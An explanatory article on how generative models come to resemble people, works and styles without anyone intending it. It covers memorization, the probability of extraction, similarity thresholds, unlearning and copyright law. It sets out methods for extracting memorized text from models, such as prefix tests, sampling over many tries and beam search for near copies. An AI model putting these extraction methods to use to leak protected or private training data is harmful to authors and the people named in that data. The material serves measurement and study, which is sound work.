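# Unintended resemblance in trained models and how developers can detect it

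## What is unintended resemblance, and what does it take to call two things alike?

In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, including one named Sky. In May 2024 the company paused Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson raised concerns. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the voice belonged to a different actress speaking naturally and "was never intended to resemble" Johansson's.

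Unintended resemblance occurs when a generative model's output resembles a particular person, work or style without the developer intending it. A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new text, pictures or sound of the same kind. The resemblance can harm the person or the owner of the work, and it can lead to a lawsuit. It is hard to look for because the developer did not choose the target and so does not know in advance whom or what to check against.

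The thing resembled can be a work, a person or a style. A work is a particular thing somebody made, such as a novel or a photograph, and its characters count too. A person is recognizable by face or voice. A style is a manner shared by many works, which makes it the vaguest of the three, though artists do complain when theirs is imitated. In a comment that appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), an anonymous artist reported that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-made imitation of McKernan's style.

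Calling a resemblance unintended also raises the question of whose intention is missing. In the table, the Darth Vader, Wonder Woman, Daniel Craig and Sky examples are real, and the others are hypothetical.

| Object | Only the developer did not intend it | Only the user did not intend it | Neither intended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | A user asks an image generator for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident and gets him | A developer builds its cartoon mascot into a drawing app, and a child who asks for a mouse gets the mascot | A user describes a warrior in a tiara and gets Wonder Woman |
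| Person | A user types Daniel Craig's name and gets his face | A developer hires a singer's sound-alike, and a user picks that voice from a menu without knowing | Sky, on OpenAI's account |
| Style | A user asks for a harbour "in the style of" a named painter | A developer tunes a model on one illustrator's drawings, and a user who wants any harbour gets that illustrator's manner | A user asks for a fantasy portrait and gets the manner of a painter whom nobody named |

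The cases in the middle column fall outside the definition because the developer wanted the likeness. But a user cannot tell them from the cases in the right-hand column, because the developer usually has the evidence that separates the two (casting notes, training choices, emails).

Users' intentions also can't be determined from their prompts. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a benchmark for image generators, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) distinguish inadvertent users, who want an ordinary picture, from adversarial ones, who want the protected character. They represent inadvertent users with indirect prompts, which describe a character, person or work, or only its general type, without naming it. But they produced these prompts by giving a language model the character's name and asking for a description that left the name out, and elsewhere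 they treat the same prompts as attempts to get around safeguards.

A model's capability is what people can get it to reproduce under deliberate pressure, while its propensity is what it reproduces in ordinary use. Red-teaming, in which people or programs do open-ended probing for failures before release, mostly reveals capability.

### Weights, prompts and sampling

A model learns from examples called training data. The model is a mathematical function with a fixed form and adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5. Its form is ax + b, its weights are 2 and 5, and changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. Modern models have billions of weights, which start out random.

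A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. A sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* starts "There are few people in England", so training on it makes "people" slightly more likely after "There are few". Another book in the training data has "sights" after the same three words, so "sights" becomes more likely too. Many image generators instead train on captioned pictures to which the training program has added random noise. The model learns to predict the noise and so remove it, until it can make a picture from pure noise and a caption.

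Given a prompt from the user, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Most products instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens those probabilities, and near zero it amounts to greedy sampling. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce a resemblance on one try and not on the next.

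### Copies and coincidences

A copy needs a causal path from the original to the output. A resemblance does not, since two people can simply sound alike.

Memorization is one such path: the storage of particular training examples in a model's weights, so that people can recover them. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann set four conditions, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). It must be possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece of training data. Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training data word for word or nearly so. (Cooper and Grimmelmann keep that term for users who do it on purpose, and use "regurgitation" when they leave intention aside.)

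Cooper and Grimmelmann give one example of memorization and one of resemblance without it. In the first, researchers at Google DeepMind typed only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and got back a photograph from its training data, a bit grainier and slightly shifted. Many different pictures would have suited that prompt, so luck is not a plausible explanation, and the photograph must be in the weights in some form. The second is a set of pictures, made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Anyone would recognize him, but the film character never had such an accident, so there was no such picture to memorize. The model combined what it had learned about Vader with what it had learned about bicycle accidents. *Star Wars* causally influenced the output, but the output was not memorized in the technical sense. Cooper and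 Grimmelmann concede that a detail such as the helmet might closely match a training image, but researchers compare whole images, so their tests would not count it.

A model can even produce a figure close to Elsa from *Frozen* with no picture of Elsa in its training data, they point out.

To judge whether a model has memorized a text, it seems right to look for material in the output that was not in the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann make this point with a program that merely repeats its prompt, which can output any text without having memorized it. They are answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who mocked the idea of blaming the model by saying that if you measure a toothpick finely enough and convert the length to text, you can "find" today's *New York Times* in it. On this view, the text comes entirely from the prompt. But in the *Times*'s complaint against OpenAI, GPT-4 received the opening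 of an article and continued with hundreds of words of the original, nearly unchanged. Memorization tests likewise give the model the start of a passage and check whether it supplies the rest.

Whether it does so on a given try is a matter of chance. If each try has probability *p* of producing the likeness, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one hit in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

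because $(1-p)^n$ is the probability of missing every time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give a case from Pythia 12B, an open language model. They supplied the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. Greedy sampling matched the passage for 36 tokens, then took a token that was slightly more probable than the right one and never got back. A greedy test would have recorded no extraction. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the full passage came out with probability 16.2%. Put *p* = 0.162 into the formula and six tries give a 65% chance of seeing it at least once; seventeen give 95%.

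Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed rates matched the predicted ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to language models that do not write strictly from left to right. The formula matters most when *p* is small. If a likeness appears once in a thousand outputs, a tester who looks at fifty will probably miss it, since the chance of seeing it is about 5%. Over a thousand outputs the chance rises to 63%, and a popular product handles a thousand requests quickly.

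### Similarity scores and their errors

Checking for an identical string of words is easy. Anything looser requires a number for how close two items are, a similarity score. For voices and images the usual route is an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a text, image or voice, so that similar items get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

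The cosine similarity of two embeddings is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The highest possible score is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. If *a* = (1, 2, 2) and *b* = (2, 1, 2), the products are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each list has length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For *a* and *c* = (2, −2, 1), the products are 2, −4 and 2, which add up to 0, so the similarity is 0.

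What a score of 0.89 means depends on the network. A network trained to tell speakers apart will place two recordings of the same person close together, whatever the words. One trained to transcribe speech may instead place recordings of the same words close together, whoever is speaking. Each score compares only two items, so a tester also needs a reference set, which is the collection of works, voices or faces to compare outputs against. A likeness to anyone outside that set gets no score.

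Next the tester picks a threshold, the value above which a score counts as a match. The choice usually has no deep justification. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) describes a common rule for text that counts a passage as approximately memorized if its BLEU score (a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share) is above 0.75. The researchers who proposed the rule chose 0.75 by reading samples and judging where the line should go. The rule can double the measured amount of memorization compared with counting only exact matches. It also counts some passages that human judges would not, and misses some that they would.

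A false match is a pair of unrelated items that a test wrongly reports as alike; a missed match is a real likeness that the test passes over. Raising the threshold trades the first error for the second. Precision is the share of reported matches that are real, and recall is the share of real matches that the test reports:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true matches}}{\text{true matches}+\text{false matches}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{true matches}}{\text{true matches}+\text{missed matches}}$$

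The detector in the image benchmark by Hoag and colleagues shows how rough these tools can be. They tested 14 models that can answer questions about an image, using 14,809 human-labelled images, 6,885 of which showed the target character, celebrity or logo. The best model classified 67.7% of the images correctly and had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 71.3%. These figures imply a precision of about 61% and a recall of about 86%. Answering "yes" to every image would have given an F1 of 63%, so 71.3% is a modest result. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels. They recorded whether an image showed one particular target, while the detector had to identify whether it showed any protected character, celebrity or logo, so correctly detecting a different one would count as a false match.

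Precision also falls when real matches are rare. Nearly half the images in that test were real matches. If only 100 out of 10,000 outputs were, a detector with the same error rates would find about 86 of them and raise about 4,800 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the matches it reported would be real. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary outputs, because the test's negatives came from image collections built around famous names, but precision would still fall as real matches became rarer.

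### What the law protects

The law has no fixed threshold for calling two things alike. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one US court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright, and another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

US law treats works, styles and persons differently. Copyright protects the expression in a work and generally not the style, though an output in an artist's style can still infringe if it reproduces protected parts of a particular picture. The owner must prove copying as well as likeness, and independent creation is a complete defence, as the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stressed in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), a ruling about "Stairway to Heaven". Direct proof of copying is rare, so owners usually show access to the work and similarities that point to copying rather than coincidence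 or a common source, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule*. Voices can't be copyrighted. Voice and face fall under the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice, or under equivalents such as the personality rights of some other countries. Most US states recognize the right of publicity, but its reach varies a lot, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. In one well-known case, a robot in a long gown, turning letters on a game-show set, evoked the television hostess Vanna White closely enough for her claim to go ahead.

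The older case about an imitated voice is the Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her manager declined. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, played her Midler's record and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler's claim concerned only the voice. The court let the claim go to trial, but limited its holding to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice in order to sell a product. The holding does not cover a developer whose synthetic voice sounds like a singer's by accident.

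## How does a model come to resemble something nobody chose?

An accidental likeness can come from repetition in the training data, from a prompt whose most common match happens to be famous, or from related material that lets the model reconstruct a work missing from its data. It can also come from choices people make during development, or from something a user puts into the conversation. These causes often combine.

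### Repetition in the training data

Each time a passage occurs in the training data, training adjusts the weights in the same direction. Over many adjustments, the probability a language model gives each continuation approaches that continuation's share of the data. If 90 of the 100 documents containing a phrase continue it the same way, that continuation should end up with a probability of about 0.9.

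The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small increase in each token's probability can raise it a lot. If each token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.9, the model produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so 61% of the time, and at 0.999, 95%.

Models don't memorize everything, though this reasoning seems to imply that they will, since a long enough opening has only one continuation in the data even if the passage occurs once. One reason is that they lack the room. The supplement to *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training image generators with openly licensed photographs, roughly estimates the limit. These generators first compress each picture, in this case to 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. The main network of Stable Diffusion 2 has 866 million weights. If each weight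 could hold one number, the network could hold about 211,000 pictures, or roughly one in ten thousand of the two billion in LAION-2B, the collection of web images it was trained on. The network of Stable Diffusion XL, about three times as large, could hold about 627,000. The estimate is crude, because pictures can be compressed further and a network also needs weights for things other than storage.

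Because the weights have so little room, they end up holding whatever lowers the total training error most, and a picture that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times in that total. A larger model has room for rarer items too. Likewise, in the measurements Satvaty and colleagues surveyed, larger language models memorize more and are more likely to reproduce linked details, such as a person's name and phone number, when those details recur in the data.

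Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, planted altered sequences in the training data of small models to test which ones they would reproduce. Some sequences had random changes, different each time. In others, a trigger was followed by one token repeated until the end. A four-layer model trained on Wikipedia text reproduced 13% of the random sequences and all of the triggered ones, while a model trained on number sequences reproduced 35% and 99.5%. This is probably because the triggered sequences all follow one rule, so each reinforces the others, while every random change has to be learned separately.

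Much repetition gets into training data without anyone choosing it. In the Flickr collection that Gokaslan and colleagues drew their photographs from, 184,889 pictures have the caption "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA", presumably because the camera's software wrote it.

### The commonest example of a type

A user who asks for a cartoon plumber in a red cap may get Nintendo's Mario, because many of the captioned pictures that fit those words show him. This can happen even if no single picture of Mario is repeated in the training data. According to *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), copyrighted characters behave more like general concepts than memorized passages, because the training data shows them in many poses, sizes and variations.

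Image generators may also favour the famous example beyond its share of the data, because of a technique called guidance. At each denoising step the program runs the network twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, give the rule as

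$$\hat\epsilon=\omega\,\epsilon(\text{prompt})+(1-\omega)\,\epsilon(\text{empty prompt})$$

where ε is the network's prediction and ω is the guidance scale, by default 7.5 in their tests. If the network predicts 1.2 at some point with the prompt and 1.0 without it, the generator uses 7.5 × 1.2 − 6.5 × 1.0 = 2.5. Whatever the words of the prompt go with in the training data comes out more strongly. If "red cap" and "moustache" go with Mario, so does the picture.

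Gokaslan and colleagues tried indirect prompts, such as "ice princess", an archaeologist "with a whip and a fedora" and a teenage wizard with round glasses. The results included close likenesses of Elsa, Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's looks, and Harry Potter. As the archaeologist example shows, one vague prompt can produce both a protected character and a real person's face. Their own model's images resembled the characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, but they judged this by eye.

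Sarna and colleagues at the insurer Munich Re asked image models for 50 characters, first by name and then by keywords, and people judged whether the pictures infringed. The keywords for Mario included a red hat, a moustache, blue overalls and white gloves. With Stable Diffusion 2, telling the model to be original cut the infringement rate for named characters by 85%, which left it at half the rate for keywords alone. This implies that keywords alone produced infringing pictures about 30% as often as names did. That figure probably overstates the risk from innocent requests, because some keywords identify the character, such as "Vibranium suit" and "Wakanda" for Black Panther and "bat-symbol" for Batman.

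On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the same instruction lowered the rate by only about 8%. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorize more, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

A language model can also have a default example. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on the Harry Potter novels as one step in an attempt to make it forget them. Afterwards, the model completed "His best friends were" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and "The scar on his" with "forehead". Either prompt could have come from almost any story, but the extra training had made details from Harry Potter the most likely endings.

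### Works missing from the training data

For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan and colleagues collected about 67 million photographs from Flickr, hoping to avoid the copyright problems of web-scraped data. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse and adapt a picture on certain terms, and about 26 million could also be used commercially. The approach seemed to work at first. Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognizable Elsa when prompted with "an image of elsa from frozen", but their small model trained on the commercial set did not.

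*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture that a CommonCanvas model made for the prompt "Mickey Mouse" and that could be judged substantially similar to the character. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026), a larger model in the same family produced recognizable versions of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. Its SpongeBob had the character's yellow skin, two front teeth and white shirt with a tie.

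The training data contained the characters, although it included no official artwork used without a licence. Bogen and colleagues found personal photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, including some from Disney World, and Alkhatib and colleagues print a training photograph for each of the five characters. Characters appear in holiday photographs through costumes, merchandise and theme parks. A photographer can license a photograph of Mickey Mouse, but not the character itself, which belongs to Disney.

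Alkhatib and colleagues say only that the model "plausibly" generalized from those photographs to the likenesses, which is conjecture. Testing it would require removing the photographs, retraining the model and seeing whether SpongeBob disappeared. Elsa's absence is consistent with this explanation. The Flickr pictures were about a decade old in 2024 and *Frozen* came out in late 2013, so the collection probably has few Elsa costumes and many Mickey Mouse ears. But the Elsa test also used a smaller model, which could explain the difference on its own.

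A second route is possible because only part of CommonCanvas started from scratch. Most of the photographs lacked usable captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues used BLIP-2, a captioning model trained on web images, to write new ones. They call these captions lossy. For example, BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears, without naming him. But the captions in their supplement include "an image of elsa from frozen" and one that repeats "pikachu". So BLIP-2 could attach a character's name to a photograph, which a generator needs to link the two.

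CommonCanvas also uses OpenCLIP, a text encoder trained on the LAION web data, to turn each prompt into numbers. OpenCLIP learned by matching captions to images, so its embedding of "SpongeBob" may already reflect what SpongeBob looks like. The image network might then need only yellow things, cartoon faces and neckties from its own data. None of these studies tested this by replacing the encoder. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built an image generator from photographs alone and, as a precaution against this possibility, used BERT, an encoder trained only on text, instead of CLIP. They did not measure how much CLIP would have added.

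The CommonCanvas pictures are better evidence of what the model can produce than of what it tends to produce. Alkhatib and colleagues named the character in every prompt and set the guidance scale between 10 and 20. They also report a random seed for each picture, and the assortment (1, 2, 5, 15, 42, 123) suggests that they tried several and kept good examples. We don't know how often an ordinary user would get SpongeBob from this model.

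Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 write as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. The original training had taken over 184,000 GPU-hours, so they did not retrain the model without the books. Instead, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"). To estimate what a model unfamiliar with the books would write, they combined Llama 2's predictions on the text with substitutions and a comparison between Llama 2 and a version given extra training on the novels. They then trained Llama 2 to make the estimated predictions when given the real text, which took about one GPU-hour. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, and the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

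Alkhatib and colleagues later asked the published model two questions. One described a magical sport with broomsticks, three hoops at each end and a small golden winged ball. The model answered "Quaffle", which is a ball in Quidditch, and attributed the game to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld*. The other question named three creators of the Marauder's Map and asked who else had created it. The model offered a hint that mentioned Beauxbatons Academy, a school in the Harry Potter novels. Neither "Quaffle" nor "Beauxbatons" was in the questions, so both must have come from the weights.

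Alkhatib and colleagues attribute this kind of leftover to other sources, such as Wikipedia articles about the novels. That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the novels' influence was already in the weights and one GPU-hour of fine-tuning may not have removed it all. A clean test needs a model trained from the start without the novels but with everything written about them.

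Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw the line in the same place in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning methods, where the model should forget the novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. They test separately whether a model can continue passages from the books word for word and whether it can answer questions about them. Most of the eight methods they tried reduced both abilities to some degree, and often reduced the model's general ability too. Even a perfect method would leave the wiki's lists of spells in place, so the model could still write a recognizable Hogwarts.

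Bogen and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. To remove Spider-Man from a model, a developer could delete every official picture and retrain, but pictures of people in Halloween costumes would remain. The developer could also delete comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form, but the model would then be useless for much else. Filtering the outputs has the same problem, because the filter has to recognize Spider-Man.

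Bogen and colleagues also apply the argument to lawsuits. A company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the output still looks similar, and claim independent creation. They reject this claim because other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the data. They also doubt the reverse experiment, in which a plaintiff shows that the likeness disappears when the work is removed. Two training runs on identical data can produce quite different outputs, so removing the work may not be what caused the change.

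### Choices that people make

Some likenesses come from people choosing among results. A company may audition actors for a synthetic voice, or generate many voices and ask listeners which they like. OpenAI says it created its Sky voice by casting an actress for her natural voice. This process can favour a likeness that nobody intended, because listeners may like a voice partly for sounding familiar.

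Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate voices sounds like some famous actress, and that listeners choose such a voice five times as readily as any other. Each chosen voice has about a 5% chance of sounding like one, and a set of five has a 22% chance of including at least one. Without the preference, that chance would be 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a mild preference can matter a lot when a company picks several voices.

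Tuning may also create a resemblance that nobody chose. Many developers tune a model by having people rate its outputs and then adjusting the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. If raters happen to prefer faces or voices that remind them of someone, the tuned model will produce more of them. This effect is conjectural, and its size is unknown.

Selecting a model for one quality can also select for an unrelated one. When raters compared pictures, they preferred those from Gokaslan and colleagues' two smaller models over those from Stable Diffusion 2 only 37% and 38% of the time. The prompts came from a general-purpose set, so there is no reason to think the raters were rewarding famous characters. But a developer choosing between these models on ratings alone would have picked Stable Diffusion 2, which also drew closer likenesses of Elsa and Indiana Jones.

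### Material from the conversation

A model computes its next output from everything in the conversation so far, including uploaded files, search results and recordings of the user. Any of this material can reappear in the output. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. The voice didn't need to be in the training data, since the user had just supplied it.

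Bogen and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the resemblance comes partly from the conversation and partly from the weights. In a hypothetical example, a developer deletes one person's records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of many similar people. A user then types in the deleted person's age and address. The model can combine these details with what it learned from the others and accurately describe that person's health. Other researchers call this "ununlearning", because the prompt brings back what the developer had removed. The same thing could happen with a fictional character. A user who pastes in two pages of a novel has supplied the names, the setting and the manner, and the model needs only general skill to continue in the same way.

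### What a check of the training data would catch

Checking for duplicates would be the most effective measure against repetition, since a program can find identical and nearly identical items. Even this is hard at full scale. Sakarvadia and colleagues say that fully auditing training data before training is typically infeasible and that retraining after every discovery is impractical. Outsiders have a harder job because they may not be able to get all the data. LAION publishes only the web addresses of its images, and many of the links have died. Gokaslan and colleagues could retrieve only about 1.1 billion of the roughly two billion images in LAION-2B.

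A check for duplicates would miss the many different pictures of Mario. To find those, a developer has to count pictures by subject, for example, how many of the moustached men in overalls are Mario. Image classifiers can do this, but only for characters the developer has thought to list.

CommonCanvas would have passed a licence check. A search for characters inside the photographs would have found some of the costumes and toys, but not all of them, judging by Ren and colleagues' attempt to remove art from a set of photographs. They discarded 4.7% of the images because of words in their captions and 16.7% because a program scored them as similar to art. About 3% of the original images contained any art, and about 0.7% still did afterwards, or roughly 65,000 pictures in a set of 9.11 million. A developer would also have to inspect the data behind every borrowed component, such as the captioning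 model and the text encoder. Outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's original CLIP because its exact training data is unknown.

A check of a synthetic voice's training data would find recordings of an actor hired under a valid contract, but nothing in those files would show whom the actor sounds like. Such a check would also miss anything a user brings to the conversation, because that material arrives after training.

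## How do developers test a language model for memorized text?

Developers have to test the trained model to find out what it memorized, because checking the training data shows only what it might have memorized.

### The prefix test

The tester draws passages at random from the training data, often thousands, and cuts each to 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the last 50 are the suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix, without any instructions, and lets it write 50 tokens by greedy sampling. If those tokens match the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction and report the percentage of passages extracted.

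In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public. The model completed about 61 (0.61%) of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data.

Developers like this test because it takes little compute and is repeatable. The model writes one short answer per passage and gives the same answer every time, so two teams can compare models with a single number. A high number can also be a sign that a model has memorized its examples instead of learning general patterns. According to Hayes and colleagues, the release reports for Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models use this test.

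Testing with greedy sampling is a poor guide to how often users will see memorized text. In Hayes and colleagues' Pythia example, greedy sampling missed a passage that random sampling produces about one time in six, because the right token ranked second at a single step. Greedy sampling can also overstate how often memorized text appears. If each token of a 50-token suffix has probability 0.9, greedy sampling reproduces the suffix every time, while random sampling does so about once in 200 tries.

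### Counting the tries

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. They call a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if the model, given the prefix *n* times, has at least probability *p* of producing the exact suffix at least once. Here *p* is the chance of success over all *n* tries. The chance on a single try is a different number, which they write as *p<sub>z</sub>*. The earlier formula for repeated tries, solved for *n*, gives the number of tries needed:

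$$ n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of generating the suffix on each try, its chance of generating it at least once is 9.6% in 10 tries, 50% in 69, and 95% in 299. So the passage is (69, 0.5)-extractable but not (10, 0.5)-extractable. Even a 1% chance of generating a 50-token suffix requires an average probability of about 0.91 per token.

The tester can learn this by running the model once on the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it gave to each actual token of the suffix. This avoids generating 299 samples and takes no more computation than the greedy test.

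Hayes and colleagues tried both measures on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are in the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy sampling extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. They can't go higher because the sampling rule allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it can never produce a suffix that contains a less probable one. The greedy rate overstates how much someone could expect to extract in a few tries. With Pythia 2.8B, it takes more than 17 tries before 1.3% of the emails each have at least a 50% chance of appearing.

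The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had a higher probabilistic rate at every number of tries. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for *n* and *p* because they depend on what might leak. For example, a phone number could do harm if it appeared once in a thousand tries, while a stock phrase could appear every time without hurting anyone.

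The result also depends on what comes before the prefix. In a real product, the model may see instructions, search results and earlier messages first. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 50,000 passages of web text, preceding each prefix with nothing, a related document or an unrelated document. Adding a document moved passages below the study's probability threshold for memorization more often than above it. But some passages exceeded the threshold only with a document in front, so a test with bare prefixes would miss them. The practical effect is probably small, because almost all the changes involved passages close to the threshold, a probability of about one in nine million.

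### Near copies

A suffix with 49 tokens right and one wrong fails the standard test, although a reader would call it a copy. Testers can allow for this by counting single-token edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions). Cooper and colleagues accept up to five edits in 50 tokens.

The probability of a near copy is harder to measure than that of an exact copy, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to change just two tokens in a suffix of 50. The tester could instead generate many samples and count the near copies, but reliably measuring an event with a 0.1% probability takes about 100,000 samples.

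Cooper and colleagues use a shortcut called beam search, which keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within five edits of the suffix. This total is a minimum because the search may have dropped some near copies.

On the Wikipedia passages, the looser rule raised the extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B to 2.57%, more than four times the rate from the standard test. The rate on Wikipedia text from after the model's training stayed near zero, so the additional matches weren't simply coincidences. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 72% chance of producing a near copy. Many differences in such near copies are trivial, such as a space after a dash.

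### How long a match has to be

Allowing edits and shortening the suffix both loosen the test, but shortening the suffix is riskier because a good language model will often guess the next few words of a text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training, and gave the model 50 tokens of each passage.

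With 10-token suffixes, greedy sampling completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, which the model can't have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore good guessing. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, and that one turned out to repeat text from the training data.

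Comparisons like this also reveal when a prompt itself supplies the information needed to produce the text. In one published method, a program searches for a prompt that is shorter than a given sentence and makes the model output that sentence. The method works on hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", but Cooper and colleagues found that it works just as well on a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Success with this method therefore isn't evidence of memorization.

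The issue is central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted novels. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues gave specially trained versions of the models plot summaries of short excerpts and collected 100 outputs for each summary. They counted a word of the book as reproduced if it fell inside any matching run of five or more words.

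In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), A. Feder Cooper objects that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A summary also gives the model the names, the events and their order, from which it can rebuild a short run of words by itself. Cooper notes that 24 of the 243 results have a reported coverage of between 20% and 51%, although no single output for those books matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. The missing check is to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained.

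Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection. When they tested books by authors other than the one used for the extra training, 76.6% of the words they counted were in runs of only five to nine words. The longest run was about 460 words, so some of the copying is real, as Cooper accepts. But the 85–90% figure does not reliably measure how much of a book the models had memorized. This matters because people planning copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the study. Cooper is not a neutral party, having co-written most of the other studies in this section.

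### Whole books in open-weight models

An average over random passages is a poor measure of how much a model has memorized of any one work. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Their program takes the first 100 tokens of a book and computes the probability that the model would produce the last 50 of them (the suffix) given the first 50. It then moves forward ten characters and repeats until the end of the book. A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one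 extracted suffix.

The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books. Half the books were a random sample, and the researchers chose the rest to include famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Most models had memorized little of most books. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who was one of the authors suing Meta. Each figure is the percentage of the book that can be extracted with at least the stated chance of success on each try.

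| Model | Book | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
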